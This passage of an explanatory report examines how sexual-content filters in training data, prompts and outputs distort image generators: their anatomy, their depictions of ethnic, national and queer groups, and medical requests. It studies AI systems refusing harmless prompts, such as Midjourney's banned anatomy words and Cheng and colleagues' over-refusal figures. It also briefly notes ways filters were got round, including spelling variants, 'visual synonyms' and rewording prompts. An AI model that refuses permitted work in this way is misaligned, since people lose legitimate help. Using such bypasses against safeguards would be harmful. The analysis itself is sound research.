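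After training the model on the billion images, the developers trained it further on 30 million attractive pictures and three million pictures from comparisons in which one image was preferred to another. If the attractive pictures were mostly upright portraits, this stage could have made the model worse at depicting other poses. In Esser and colleagues' tests, training on preferences raised the largest model's score from 0.68 to 0.71, so it can help with some things, but they did not report its effect on anatomy.

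Some of the safety measures went beyond data filtering. In its *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium* FAQ, Stability AI mentions "embedded safeguards" and says it trained the model to resist requests for unsafe content. If that training taught the model to spoil pictures of nudity, it could also have taught it to spoil harmless pictures that it treats as similar, such as a woman lying on a beach. Users who blamed "censorship" would then have been right that the effort to block unsafe content caused the problem, but wrong that data filtering was the method responsible.

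A 404 Media report fits this explanation. It said that, for some users, the model drew bodies better when they listed sexual terms among the things it should avoid. Those instructions may have steered the model away from whatever it had been trained to draw as a safeguard. This is speculation based on a few users' experiments, and Stability AI has not described how the safeguards worked.

Version 3.5, released in October 2024, changed too many things at once to identify the cause. The table shows the same difficulty throughout the release history:

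| Release | Filter for sexual images | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, November 2022 | LAION's classifier, threshold 0.1 | New text encoder, training from scratch |
| 2.1, December 2022 | Extra training, mostly at 0.98 | More data, more training |
| SDXL, July 2023 | Not disclosed | Larger model |
| 3 Medium, June 2024 | Explicit images removed, threshold not disclosed | New design, AI-written captions, further training on attractive and preferred pictures |
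| 3.5 Medium, October 2024 | "Filtered" data, no details | Revised design, different mix of data, new training schedule |

Stability AI's *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* says that 3 Medium fell short of the company's standards but does not mention any change to the sexual-content filter. The new Medium model has 2.5 billion parameters, only a quarter more than the old one. It also uses a technique that keeps certain values inside the model from growing too large during training. Esser and colleagues had found that high-resolution training could become unstable without this technique, and Basse said that 3.5 was the company's first release to use it.

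Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium* model card recommends a setting called Skip Layer Guidance for better anatomy. At each step of generating an image, the program makes an extra prediction with some of the model's layers switched off, then pushes the image away from that poorer prediction. If this improves a body, the model must already have learned more about anatomy than its ordinary images show. So at least some of version 3.5's errors don't come from photographs missing from the training data, and the same may have been true of version 3.

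### What a controlled test would need

A controlled test would train four models with the same design, captions and number of steps, changing only the pictures. All the training sets would have to exclude child sexual abuse material. The first model would train on all the remaining pictures, the second on those that human reviewers did not judge sexual, and the third on those that a classifier scored below 0.1. The fourth would train on as many pictures as the third, chosen at random from the first model's set.

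If removing only the truly sexual pictures made clothed bodies look worse, that would support Maier's argument that models learn anatomy from nudes. If bodies got worse only with the classifier's filter, the classifier's mistakes would be the more likely cause. The model trained with pictures removed at random would show whether having less data was enough to cause the damage.

People who did not know which model made each picture would then count limbs and joints in pictures of clothed people standing, sitting and lying down. If 20% of the bodies from one model and 25% from another were deformed, the researchers would need about 1,100 pictures from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to repeat some of the training from a different random start, test the models before and after any fine-tuning, and include at least two model sizes.

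The main obstacle is computing time. According to the version 2 model card, training version 1 took an estimated 200,000 hours on a high-end processor, so training four such models would take 800,000 hours before any repeats. Researchers could train smaller models, but a small model might fail at anatomy for reasons that wouldn't affect a large one.

Few developers disclose enough about their filters for outsiders to reproduce them. Ziv and Sharif are an exception. They report removing images that scored 0.2 or more when they trained a faster version of FLUX.1-dev, an openly available generator. But FLUX.1-dev had already learned to draw people from other data, so the anatomy in the faster version's images would be little evidence of the filter's effect.

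The filtered and unfiltered models that Friedrich and colleagues released are better suited to the question. Researchers could use each to generate pictures of people lying on grass and count the deformed bodies. The models were trained on AI-generated pictures, which may contain anatomical errors, but these should affect the filtered and unfiltered versions about equally.

### Male and female nudes in ten models

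The largest set of figures on anatomy in Stable Diffusion comes from a study of nudes, *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024). Schneider and Hagendorff tested ten Stable Diffusion models, the five most downloaded on Hugging Face and the five most downloaded on Civitai. They ran ten prompts for sexual pictures of men and ten for sexual pictures of women 20 times each on every model, which gave 2,000 pictures of each sex.

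The models hid or cropped out the genitals in 54.15% of the male pictures and 18.4% of the female ones. They also drew men with a vulva in 12% of pictures, and sometimes with a mixture of male and female organs. The paper does not specify whether the 12% refers to all the male pictures or only to those with visible genitals. Every woman whose genitals were visible had female ones.

Schneider and Hagendorff think the models were trained on many more female nudes than male ones, and on many pictures of vulvas but few of penises. This explanation is reasonable, though they did not examine the training data. They found the pattern especially strong in Epic Realism and Dream Shaper, two models from Civitai that users had trained further on pictures they chose.

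The study cannot show what filtering does, because it includes neither version 2.0 nor version 2.1. The ten models were versions 1.4 and 1.5, SDXL and a faster variant of it, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and five models modified by users. Of Stability AI's own models in the study, only Stable Diffusion 3 Medium had a published account of strict filtering for explicit images, and it also differed from the rest in size, design and later training. It had the highest pass rate on the study's safety check, 55% against an average of 35.5%, but its built-in safeguards may partly explain this.

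Schneider and Hagendorff found that the models drew men's bodies less accurately than women's. This is also the opposite of what the classifier audit would suggest, since a filter built on LAION's classifier should remove more information about women's bodies. An imbalance in the nudes that people post online would explain the gap without any filter.

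## Ethnicity, nationality and sexual orientation in filtered data

Some words for groups of people appear on the web largely as labels for pornography. Pornographic sites sort their videos using words such as "Latina", "lesbian" and "Desi" (which describes people and things from India, Pakistan and neighbouring countries). A generator trained on web captions therefore learns what Latina women look like partly from pornography, and a filter that removes pornography also removes many of the pictures captioned "Latina".

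This can happen even if the classifier treats every skin tone alike. The classifiers Leu and colleagues audited flagged lighter-skinned people more often.

### "Desi", "Latina" and "nun" in LAION-400M

In September 2021, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe typed ordinary words into a public search page for the LAION-400M collection (*Multimodal datasets*, 2021). Searches for "Asian", "Indian", "Nigerian", "Latina", "aunty" and "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother) all returned images that clearly came from pornographic sites.

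The search page used CLIP to rank its results, so the ranking could have moved pornography to the top. To check the data itself, the researchers downloaded the captions and web addresses of all 414 million images and selected the captions that contained a given word. They then counted how many of these had any of seven terms, such as "porn", "sex", "adult" or "hot", in the caption or address. The last column of the table shows how many of those images LAION had tagged as NSFW.

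| Word in the caption | Images | Images with a listed term | Of those, tagged NSFW by LAION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 34.1% | 1.4% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28.2% | 8.6% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16.4% | 9.9% |

These counts are rough. "Hot" also appears in innocent captions, and if the search matched parts of words, it would have counted "photo" and "hotel" too, so some of the images that LAION left untagged may have been harmless. The researchers also gave no figure for a word such as "German", so the table doesn't show how unusual these shares are. But the pornographic search results make it unlikely that miscounting explains the whole effect.

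LAION also tagged some images "unsure", and the effect of removing them would vary widely by caption term. Removing images tagged either "NSFW" or "unsure" would delete 62% of those captioned "Latina" but only 21% of those captioned "Desi".

Birhane and colleagues also found harmless pictures with obscene captions. A filter that checks only images keeps these pairs, so the model learns to connect an ordinary face with obscene words, while a filter that checks only captions deletes the harmless pictures. The researchers recommend checking image and text together.

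### Image searches for women by nationality

In 2021, the German broadcaster DW analysed more than 20,000 images and websites and found a similar pattern in Google's image search. Google's classifier rated over 40% of the results for Brazilian and Dominican women as likely to be racy, compared with 5% for German women and 4% for American women. The journalists looked through all the flagged pictures and judged the results useful despite the classifier's known biases.

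They also examined the web pages behind the pictures. Of the first 100 results for "Ukrainian women", 61 led to pages that treated women as sexual objects, many run by dating sites or agencies offering foreign brides. The figure was 16 for "German women" and 6 for "French women". A nudity classifier would pass many of these pictures because the women are fully dressed, but a generator could still learn from the captions to associate Ukrainian women with being advertised to foreign men.

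Searching in English returned far more racy pictures than searching in Portuguese. Of the pictures returned for "Brazilian women", 41% were racy, compared with 9% for the same phrase in Portuguese, "mulheres brasileiras". The English phrase seems to lead to pictures published for foreign men. If captions follow the same pattern, a model trained on a collection with more Portuguese captions would depict Brazilian women in a less sexualised way. However, DW's percentages describe the top search results, and the share of racy pictures in a training collection could be quite different.

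### What a filter does to a sexualised word

The removal formula shows why such a word is hard to filter well. Suppose that 28.2% of the images captioned "Latina" really are sexual, as the rough count above suggests, and so are 4% of those captioned with a comparison word. The comparison word and the error rates in this table are invented, and each filter makes mistakes at the same rate for both words.

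| Filter | "Latina" images removed | Sexual share of those left | Comparison images removed | Sexual share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28.2% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Loose (recall 30%, false positive rate 0.5%) | 8.8% | 21.6% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Strict (recall 95%, false positive rate 8%) | 32.5% | 2.1% | 11.5% | 0.2% |
| Perfect | 28.2% | 0% | 4.0% | 0% |

A perfect filter removes seven times as large a share of the "Latina" images, even though it classifies every image correctly. The loose filter keeps 90% of them, but more than 20% of those it keeps are sexual. If 70% of a word's images were sexual before filtering, 62% of the images left by the loose filter would be sexual.

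If enough ordinary pictures remain, reweighting can make up for the images the filter removed. After the perfect filter, giving each remaining "Latina" image a weight of 1.39 would restore the word's original influence in training without bringing back any pornography.

### Absence or a sexualised presence

A developer who can't find more ordinary pictures has to choose between showing a group less often and letting the model learn a sexualised picture of it. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, show what the second outcome looks like. They asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for 50 front-facing photos of a woman from each of 27 countries, and had a classifier score how "sexy" the results were, from 0 to 1:

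| Woman from | Average "sexy" score |
|---|---|
| Venezuela | 0.77 |
| Colombia | 0.73 |
| Peru | 0.63 |
| Mexico | 0.62 |
| India | 0.39 |
| USA | 0.32 |
| Egypt | 0.28 |
| UK | 0.16 |
| Ethiopia | 0.14 |
| Japan | 0.13 |

Although the prompts asked for nothing sexual, the pictures of Latin American, Indian and Egyptian women emphasised breasts and hips, while American and European women mostly appeared in head-and-shoulders portraits. The output check also replaced 17 of the 150 pictures for Colombia, Venezuela and Peru with black squares.

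The ranking is more reliable than the scores. The classifier should divide a total of 1 among five categories, yet the averages for "sexy" and "neutral" add up to 1.24 for Colombia. The classifier may also be biased against some women. But Ghosh and Caliskan saw the same difference when they looked at the pictures, and Latin American women also ranked far above American women in DW's search results.

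Stability AI filtered this model's training data, but the model still produced the sexualised pictures. The filtering may have reduced them, or it may have increased them by removing more ordinary pictures than suggestive ones.

There is still a strong case for strict filtering. Birhane and colleagues found images of rape in LAION-400M, and they argue that the people in such collections never agreed to be there and that marginalised groups suffer most when AI systems fail. A sexualised default also affects people who make innocent requests, such as a teacher who wants a picture of a Colombian scientist. If Colombians are merely rarer in the training data, the teacher can still specify the nationality in the prompt, provided the model has seen enough ordinary images of Colombians to draw one.

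The case for a looser filter is that a model can't depict people who rarely appear in its training data. A strict filter also mistakenly removes ordinary pictures of these people, which would correct the sexualised impression of them.

In *Stereotypes and Smut*, Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023) asked 35 people who were transgender, non-binary or otherwise not cisgender to rate seven ways a generator could handle words for their identities. The respondents strongly disliked having the model ignore those words, even with a notice explaining that this was meant to prevent offensive pictures. Leaving the models unchanged was also fairly unpopular, though a few people preferred it. Training the models on more pictures of people like them was by far the most popular option.

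More pictures would resolve the dilemma, because the developer could then filter strictly and still have plenty of ordinary examples. But some respondents worried that a labelled collection of pictures of transgender people could help someone build software to identify them. The respondents all knew something about AI, and most were white and lived in Western countries, so their answers are weak evidence of what women in Colombia or India would choose.

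### A filter that selects for matching captions

Filters unrelated to sexual content can also make a group rarer. Hong and colleagues studied CLIP-filtering, which discards images that match their captions poorly. LAION-400M required a CLIP similarity of at least 0.3 between image and caption. DataComp, a later project, kept the best-matching 30% of its pairs, which meant a cutoff of 0.243 with a different version of CLIP.

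Birhane and colleagues give an example of how such a cutoff can go wrong. They paired a photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins with two captions. "This is a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag" scored 0.28 and would have failed LAION's test, while a caption describing her as "a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" scored 0.31 and would have passed. The difference may be due to CLIP's gender bias, or to the fact that only the second caption mentions the jumpsuit.

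Hong and colleagues ran DataComp's filter on 12.8 million image-caption pairs and compared how often it kept pairs related to different groups. The data had no labels for who was pictured, so they inferred it. They searched captions for words such as "lesbian" and "Muslim", and used Amazon's face software to estimate gender and age. They also used CLIP to match each face with the most similar faces among photographs of 597 people who had stated their own gender and race. In a test on known faces, the matching got gender right every time and race right 90.6% of the time, but it got race right for only 65% of Latina women.

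| Inferred group | Share kept by the filter |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 30% |
| Captions in English | 48% |
| Captions with "woman" or "women" | 61% |
| Faces matched to men | 28% |
| Faces matched to women | 25% |
| Faces matched to Black men | 35% |
| Faces matched to Black women | 29% |

Captions with "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual", "homosexual" or "transgender" passed the filter much less often than captions with other identity words. The filter doesn't look for sexual content, so pornography can't be the direct reason. The gap may arise because sexual orientation is usually not visible in a photograph. A photograph of a man at a desk matches "man at a desk" better than "gay man at a desk", even if both captions are true. Captions may also differ on websites that mention these identities. The researchers did not test either explanation.

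Among children and teenagers, the filter kept a larger share of girls than of boys. From the age of 20, it kept a larger share of men than of women, and an especially small share of older women. In each case, the group that lost the larger share was already rarer in the original data. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, because the filter widens an existing gap.

The filter also kept English captions at a higher rate than captions in other languages. English made up 35.5% of the captions before filtering. If the sample as a whole passed at the usual 30%, English would make up about 57% afterwards, and only about a fifth of the captions in other languages would remain. Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese came next, and websites from non-Western countries generally passed at lower rates than Western ones. Much of this comes from CLIP's training on English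 captions. When the researchers looked only at English text, the regional gap shrank and some non-Western regions had high pass rates.

DW found far fewer racy pictures of Brazilian women under the Portuguese phrase than under the English one, so a filter that favours English captions may remove the pictures that would have balanced the sexualised ones.

Exclusion amplification doesn't hold for every group. Faces matched to white people made up two-thirds of the sample but passed the filter less often than faces matched to Black or Latino people. Faces matched to Asian people passed least often. Captions with words for Asian or Latin American people passed more often when they also mentioned women rather than men. Hong and colleagues connect this with the long history of sexualising these women, but they did not check whether the pictures were sexual, and fashion photographs with good captions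 could produce the same result.

DataComp had run separate NSFW filters before CLIP-filtering, but they missed a good deal. Of about 400,000 pairs whose websites the researchers could classify, 4,104 came from sites in a category that covers pornography, nudity, violence and extremism. CLIP-filtering kept 1,038 of these, or 25%, which is only slightly below its usual rate. The researchers found 211 sexually explicit captions among the 4,104 pairs, and 11 of those passed CLIP-filtering. They chose not to look at the most disturbing pictures, so the explicit captions are the clearest evidence that sexual material survived. They estimate that 6.3 to 7.2 million captions in the full collection of 12.8 billion pairs are explicit.

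### Blocked words in a text collection

Filtering text for sexualised words can remove a lot of harmless material. C4, a collection of web pages used to train language models, left out every page that contained even one word from a list of "bad" words. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) recreated C4 without this step and found that the list had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages.

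The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 of the groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

Words for sexual orientation were more likely to disappear than words for race or ethnicity. When the researchers read a small sample of removed pages, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive. Several of these pages were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the removed "lesbian" pages were sexual or offensive, so even a careful human reader would have removed many of them, but the list's mistakes added substantially to the loss.

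The list also removed pages in some dialects more often than others. It removed 42% of the pages that software classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. The software was trained on tweets and census data, so its labels are approximate, but the gap is very large.

Dodge and colleagues advise against blocklists for this purpose. Their figures don't apply to image filters, because a nudity classifier doesn't process words such as "lesbian". The figures are more relevant to developers who also delete pictures based on their captions or web addresses.

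### Tests on queer subjects

Ungless and colleagues come closest to a direct test of sexual-content filters on LGBTQ+ subjects. They gave three generators matching prompts that named different identities, such as "transgender person at a corporate event", and had people describe 984 of the resulting pictures. Stable Diffusion 1.5's output check blacked out pictures for prompts with "transgender" more often than for prompts with any other identity. The same prompt could produce three pictures and one black square, so the wording alone did not determine which pictures were blacked out.

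Nudity still appeared in 12% of the pictures for prompts with "trans" or "transgender" and 14% of those for "two-spirit", a term that some Indigenous North Americans use for their gender. Both shares were significantly higher than for prompts that said only "man", "woman" or "person". These figures combine all three generators, so they don't give an error rate for Stable Diffusion's check.

The extra black squares may not have been mistakes. If a model generates nude pictures of transgender people more often, even an accurate check will block more of their pictures. The study did not report what the blocked pictures showed, so we can't tell whether this happened. Either way, a user who wanted a picture of a transgender person at a corporate event got fewer usable results.

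In *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues gave 13 queer artists access to DALL·E 3 for five weeks. The system rejected 401 of the artists' 2,092 prompts. The 40 words that best predicted rejection included "erotic", "fetish", "lgbtqia", "multigender" and "female", while "male" was among the words that best predicted acceptance.

The same list of rejected words includes "police", "banana" and "robot". The artists repeated many prompts, so one person's experiments could easily push a harmless word up the list. Some rejections also concerned politics or violence. The researchers call the analysis supporting evidence rather than an audit. To test whether the filter treats queer subjects differently, someone would need to submit pairs of prompts such as "two men kissing" and "a man and a woman kissing" many times each.

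One artist gave DALL·E 3 the prompt "intimacy" 24 times. It refused five times, and none of the 19 pictures it produced showed a same-sex couple. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because even if one picture in 20 normally showed such a couple, a set of 19 would contain none more than a third of the time.

Taylor and colleagues suggest letting adults choose weaker filters while continuing to act against sexual images of people who haven't consented. That would help an artist whose request is blocked, but it can't restore pictures that a training-data filter removed. Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing how generators trained with and without a sexual-content filter depict gay, lesbian or transgender people.

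### Non-Western dress and customary nudity

There is even less evidence on customary dress. In some communities, women go bare-breasted in daily life or at ceremonies. Detectors of exposed breasts cannot take this custom into account, so they very likely flag photographs of women dressed this way. But no published audit appears to have measured how often they do, or how many photographs of customary dress a training-data filter removes.

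The closest figures are for finished pictures and come from *CuRe* (2025), a test of how generators depict different cultures. In its fashion category, DALL·E 3 returned pictures for 97.6% of attempts and Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 99.1%. These rates suggest that generators rarely block cultural clothing outright, but they don't show whether the generators drew the clothes correctly or covered skin that should have been bare.

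A proper audit could use photographs from museums and community archives, with the communities' permission, and have people from each culture label them as ordinary, ceremonial or sexual. It would also need Western photographs with the same amount of bare skin, such as beach scenes. If the classifier flagged both sets equally often, the main problem would be how it treats bare skin. If it flagged the non-Western photographs more often, the likely cause would be something else it had learned, perhaps from the captions such pictures have on the web.

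## Blocked words, refused requests and medical images

A training-data filter limits what a model can draw. Prompt filters and output checks work after training, and they can block harmless pictures that the model is able to draw. Medical requests are especially likely to be blocked by mistake, because a midwife, a biology student and someone looking for pornography may all use the same words for the same body parts.

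### Midjourney's banned words

In early 2023, the image generator Midjourney rejected any prompt that contained "placenta", "fallopian tubes", "mammary glands", "sperm", "uterine", "urethra", "cervix", "hymen" or "vulva". Some users who tried these words also temporarily lost access, according to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn*, which summarised a report by MIT Technology Review. Midjourney accepted words for other organs, such as "liver" and "kidney".

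Julia Rockwell, a clinical data analyst in North Carolina, ran into the ban when she tried to make a fun picture of a placenta for a friend who studies the organ. The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* reports her case and lists other banned words, including "condom" and "IUD", a contraceptive device. Midjourney generated pictures of antique stethoscopes but blocked "speculum", the instrument doctors use for gynaecological examinations.

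A word list costs almost nothing to run, and a developer can add a word within minutes of seeing someone misuse it. But the filter checks only for listed words, not their context, so it blocks "a placenta in a biology textbook" for the same reason it blocks a request for gore.

Word lists also miss terms their writers did not think of. Midjourney blocked Rockwell's prompt "gynecological exam" but accepted the British spelling, "gynaecological". The resulting pictures showed nudity and injuries unrelated to medical treatment. When The Intercept's reporter tried the same phrase, one picture showed a naked woman screaming on an examination table with a slash across her throat.

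Those pictures also help explain why Midjourney had a list of blocked words. The model seems to have associated gynaecology with nudity and violence, so a student with an innocent request could have received something horrifying. David Holz, Midjourney's founder, defended the ban as a temporary measure while the company "improves things on the AI side". He said moderators tracked how people used words and what pictures the model produced, and changed the list periodically.

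This method could lead to a ban on "cervix" but not "liver" even if the moderators judged every prompt fairly. Midjourney did not publish real numbers, but suppose users type each word in 1,000 prompts a month, and 700 of the "cervix" prompts but only 50 of the "liver" prompts are attempts at pornography or gore. Banning "cervix" would stop 700 bad requests and 300 good ones, while banning "liver" would stop 50 bad requests and 950 good ones. A moderator could reasonably ban only "cervix", even though people with a good reason to use the word would get no image.

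Marzyeh Ghassemi, who leads a machine-learning and health laboratory at MIT, thought the ban was misguided and could worsen existing inequalities, according to Community Jameel's *AI image generator Midjourney blocks porn by banning words*. Bill Howe of the University of Washington, who worked on the study of sexual objectification in models like CLIP, told The Intercept that companies ban words because it is the cheapest and quickest fix. He said this produces "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives".

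Howe would rather fix the training data, either by balancing the numbers of sexualized pictures of men and women or by removing all such pictures. But removing them has side effects too. OpenAI found that its filtered GLIDE model drew fewer women.

Holz said he was already testing a replacement, "much smarter" software that would not rely on banned words. A filter that takes the whole prompt into account could accept the biology student's request, but Holz gave no figures on how often the new software made mistakes.

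### Abortion prompts

The Intercept's reporter had discovered the filters by asking for "pills used in medication abortion" in the style of Matisse. Both Midjourney and DALL·E 2 blocked the request. Midjourney displayed a warning that the word "abortion" was banned and that users who got around the filter might lose access. DALL·E 2 displayed only a notice that the request might not follow its content policy.

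From Midjourney's message, innocent users could learn exactly what to rephrase, but so could people trying to get around the filter. DALL·E 2's message revealed less, so users had to guess whether the problem was "abortion", "pills" or the combination.

A painting of pills contains no nudity, so the picture itself cannot have been the reason for the block. Midjourney described its limits as similar to those of a PG-13 film, which can show a packet of pills. The company may have been worried about what its model would draw. When the reporter avoided the banned word and asked for a "pregnancy termination", Midjourney returned a grotesque picture, like a scene from a horror film.

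Renee Bracey Sherman, director of We Testify, an organisation for people who have had abortions, feared that such bans would cut off poor people and women of colour from information they need. Generated images carry little medical information, so the bans probably have a more direct effect on people who illustrate articles, leaflets and campaigns. Many of them can use a photograph or hire an artist, but a small clinic may not have the money.

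### Checks that use the whole prompt

Many newer systems use a language model to check prompts. The model processes the whole request and either gives it a risk score or decides whether to refuse it. In principle, it can distinguish "a nurse explaining a breast scan" from a sexual request that also contains the word "breast".

These checks can still refuse harmless prompts and allow harmful ones. Cheng and colleagues wrote harmless prompts that sounded risky, then made a harmful version of each. DALL·E 3's website refused 74% of the harmless prompts about illegal activities but only 67% of the harmful ones. For example, it refused a scene from a video game in which the player plans heroin smuggling routes, but accepted the matching prompt about criminals in a dimly lit warehouse. Both prompts mentioned heroin smuggling routes, so a simple word list would have treated them alike.

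The labels in this test are debatable too. Many people would see the warehouse prompt as an ordinary scene from a crime film. Cheng and colleagues used an AI model to decide which prompts were harmless. People who checked samples from each category agreed with more than 92% of its "harmless" labels.

For sexual content, the test counts material as harmful if it is meant to arouse or if it promotes sexual services, but exempts sex education and wellness. The table shows how five systems handled about 200 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. The researchers tested fewer prompts on DALL·E 3's website because they had to test them by hand. A response counts as safe if the system refused or if at least two of three AI models judged the picture harmless.

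| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 62% | 99.5% | 100% |
| DALL·E 3, website | 36.5% | 100% | 100% |
| DALL·E 3, programming interface | 34% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 7.5% | 16.5% | 39.7% |

Cheng and colleagues concluded that safer systems also refuse more harmless requests. Across all their categories, they found a rank correlation of 0.898 between safety and refusal of harmless requests, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They seem to have counted each system's result in each group of categories as a separate point. The correlation is 0.7 when only the five systems' overall averages are used, and five systems are too few to establish a general rule.

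The results for sexual content suggest that developers could refuse fewer harmless prompts with little loss of safety. Four of the systems responded safely to nearly every harmful prompt, but they refused between 34% and 68% of harmless ones. Imagen 3 refused twice as many harmless prompts as DALL·E 3's programming interface did, but stopped only about one more harmful prompt in 200.

Still, the stricter systems might catch more of the "visual synonyms" that fooled early versions of DALL·E 3. This test could not detect that advantage because its harmful prompts were all straightforward. The researchers also set FLUX1.1 Pro's tolerance for unsafe content to its lowest level, so people who use a more relaxed setting should get fewer refusals.

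### Checks on the finished picture

FLUX1.1 Pro and Stable Diffusion 3.5 both relied on an output check in this test. FLUX's check blocked almost all harmful requests and most harmless ones. Stable Diffusion's checker, which compares each picture with a short list of concepts in CLIP, blocked few requests of either kind.

Stable Diffusion produced a harmless picture for another 23% of the harmful prompts, without blocking anything. Filtering may have left little explicit material in its training data, or the model may have misinterpreted some of the prompts.

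An output check can be right to block a picture even when the request was innocent. Even with the checker running, 6% of the harmless prompts about sexual content produced harmful pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, so some of the 7.5% it blocked were probably sexual too. The test counts all of these blocks as over-refusal. That is fair to users, who asked for nothing wrong, but it probably overstates how often the checker made a mistake.

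Cheng and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the harmless prompts before submitting them. On DALL·E 3's website, refusals in the sexual category fell from 36.5% to 7%. The drop was smaller on Imagen 3 (from 68% to 50.5%) and FLUX1.1 Pro (from 62% to 41.9%). An output check examines the generated image, so politer wording helps only if it changes what the model draws.

The rewriting kept the original meaning in only 66.2% of cases. Adding context, such as saying that a picture was for teaching, usually preserved the meaning, but replacing a sensitive word with a vague one often changed it. For example, if a nurse asked for a picture of a "breast examination" and the rewriting changed this to a "health check", the generator would probably produce a picture of a doctor with a stethoscope.

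### Nudity in medical pictures

During an early trial of DALL·E 3, OpenAI found that the system sometimes produced nudity "in a medical context". It listed these pictures among harmful outputs that broke its content policy, and used them to improve the system. A filter that blocks an accurate picture of a breast examination because it shows a bare breast is applying that policy correctly, so a better classifier would not help a nurse who asked for the picture.

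A developer has some reason to be strict, because anyone who wants a nude picture can add "medical" to the prompt, and an output check cannot distinguish a medical student from someone pretending to be one. But the European Union's ban exempts medical uses, so it does not require a rule this broad.

A medical request may also have to pass several successive filters. The word list may block "cervix", the language model may refuse, and the output check may misclassify an image of an examination as pornography, as commercial image classifiers did with a cancer institute's photograph. If three filters each wrongly and independently stopped 10% of such requests, about 27% would fail.

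No published study appears to have counted how often generators refuse requests for breast or gynaecological pictures. Medical researchers have mostly studied the pictures they obtained, many of which were poor.

Kenig and colleagues found that the image generator Craiyon sexualized breasts, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Esthetics* (2026), a review of AI in plastic surgery. Their prompts included "beautiful breasts", and 83% of the breasts in the resulting pictures were oversized. The expert observers agreed that every picture was sexually suggestive. They found no such bias in pictures of men or of other body parts. The word "beautiful" may have contributed to the bias, so the result is weak evidence of how Craiyon would respond to a clinical prompt. But a surgeon who used these pictures to show patients what to expect would mislead them.

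Generators also make serious mistakes with organs that no nudity filter should affect. In one test described in *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education* (2026), DALL·E 3 drew 110 pictures of normal hearts and hearts with birth defects. Reviewers judged 80.8% of the pictures anatomically wrong or invented, and 78.1% unusable for teaching. The labels were wrong 85.2% of the time.

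Image generators do not depict hands much better. *Limitations of Artificial Intelligence Generated Images for Hand Surgery Patient Education* compared six generators with a control set of pictures. DALL·E matched the control for detail and clarity, with a score of 2.00, but scored only 0.80 for anatomical accuracy. That was still the highest accuracy score of the six, and Craiyon had the lowest at 0.06.

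A badly drawn cervix is therefore weak evidence of a filter's effect, because the same generator might draw a heart just as badly. To detect that effect, researchers would need to test both sexual and other organs, and check whether the sexual organs came out worse by more than a difference in difficulty could explain.

The studies of skin suggest that generators will draw at least some medical conditions. *Exploring the Potential of DALL-E 2 in Pediatric Dermatology* (2024) tested the generator on 12 childhood skin conditions, using both the name and a description of each. Of the 24 pictures assessed, 18 looked like photographs and six were cartoons. The paper does not report whether DALL·E 2 refused any requests.

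Image generators can also leave groups of patients out of medical pictures. In *Introducing Artificial Intelligence into Surgical Practice for Cancer Care* (2026), every picture that ChatGPT and Gemini made about skin-cancer surgery showed white skin. Skin cancer is most common in white people, but doctors often diagnose it later in people with darker skin, so leaving them out could do more harm. In *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools in Cosmetic Surgery* (2023), three generators showed only women when asked for pictures of nose, face and eyelid surgery. Nearly all the women had light skin, and none looked older than 50.

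Neither result is enough to show that nudity filters are the cause. Clinics' advertisements probably show mostly young women with light skin, and a model trained on them would depict the same kinds of patients even without filtering.

### Medical models trained on clinical photographs

Some researchers have avoided the filters on commercial generators by training their own models. Chartier and colleagues trained BreastGAN on 1,235 paired clinical images to predict how breasts would look after enlargement surgery. *Artificial Intelligence and Esthetics* reports that BreastGAN's pictures were comparable to a senior surgeon's real results.

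A developer may need far fewer photographs when starting from an existing model. In *Synergistic pairing of synthetic image generation with disease classification modeling*, researchers trained Stable Diffusion further on 10 clinical pictures of penises with disease caused by the human papillomavirus, to make synthetic pictures for training software that recognises the disease. The model first drew the genital area inaccurately, so they had it concentrate on the lesions instead.

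Those errors resemble the badly drawn male nudes in Schneider and Hagendorff's study, and filtering is again only one possible cause. With only 10 new photographs, the researchers could train the model to depict warts but could not easily correct how it depicts anatomy in general.

This approach suits a hospital that has clinical photographs, permission to use them and someone who can train a model, but it's of little use to a school nurse who needs one diagram quickly.

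### Refusals with other causes

Image generators can refuse requests related to bodies or women for reasons unrelated to sex. *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients* examined generated photographs of the faces of patients with 14 diseases. It excluded DALL·E, Gemini and Stable Diffusion because the companies' guidelines prohibited pictures of patients. Since the study needed only faces, the reason was more likely privacy or the risk of misleading medical pictures than nudity.

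Some refusals are correct. *Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Safeguards* (2026) tested requests for pictures that could harm public health. ChatGPT refused to show drinking during pregnancy as safe, and Gemini refused to make a picture that stigmatised overweight people. Anyone who counted refused pictures of pregnant or overweight people without reading the prompts would mistake these for over-refusals.

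Sexual content accounted for a minority of the refusals in the test by Cheng and colleagues. Harmless prompts about sex made up about 26% of the refusals by Imagen 3, 20% of those by DALL·E 3's programming interface and 8% of those on DALL·E 3's website. These shares can be calculated because the test's nine categories had equal weight in the averages. The website refused about 90% of harmless prompts about privacy, such as requests for a fictional spy's driving licence.

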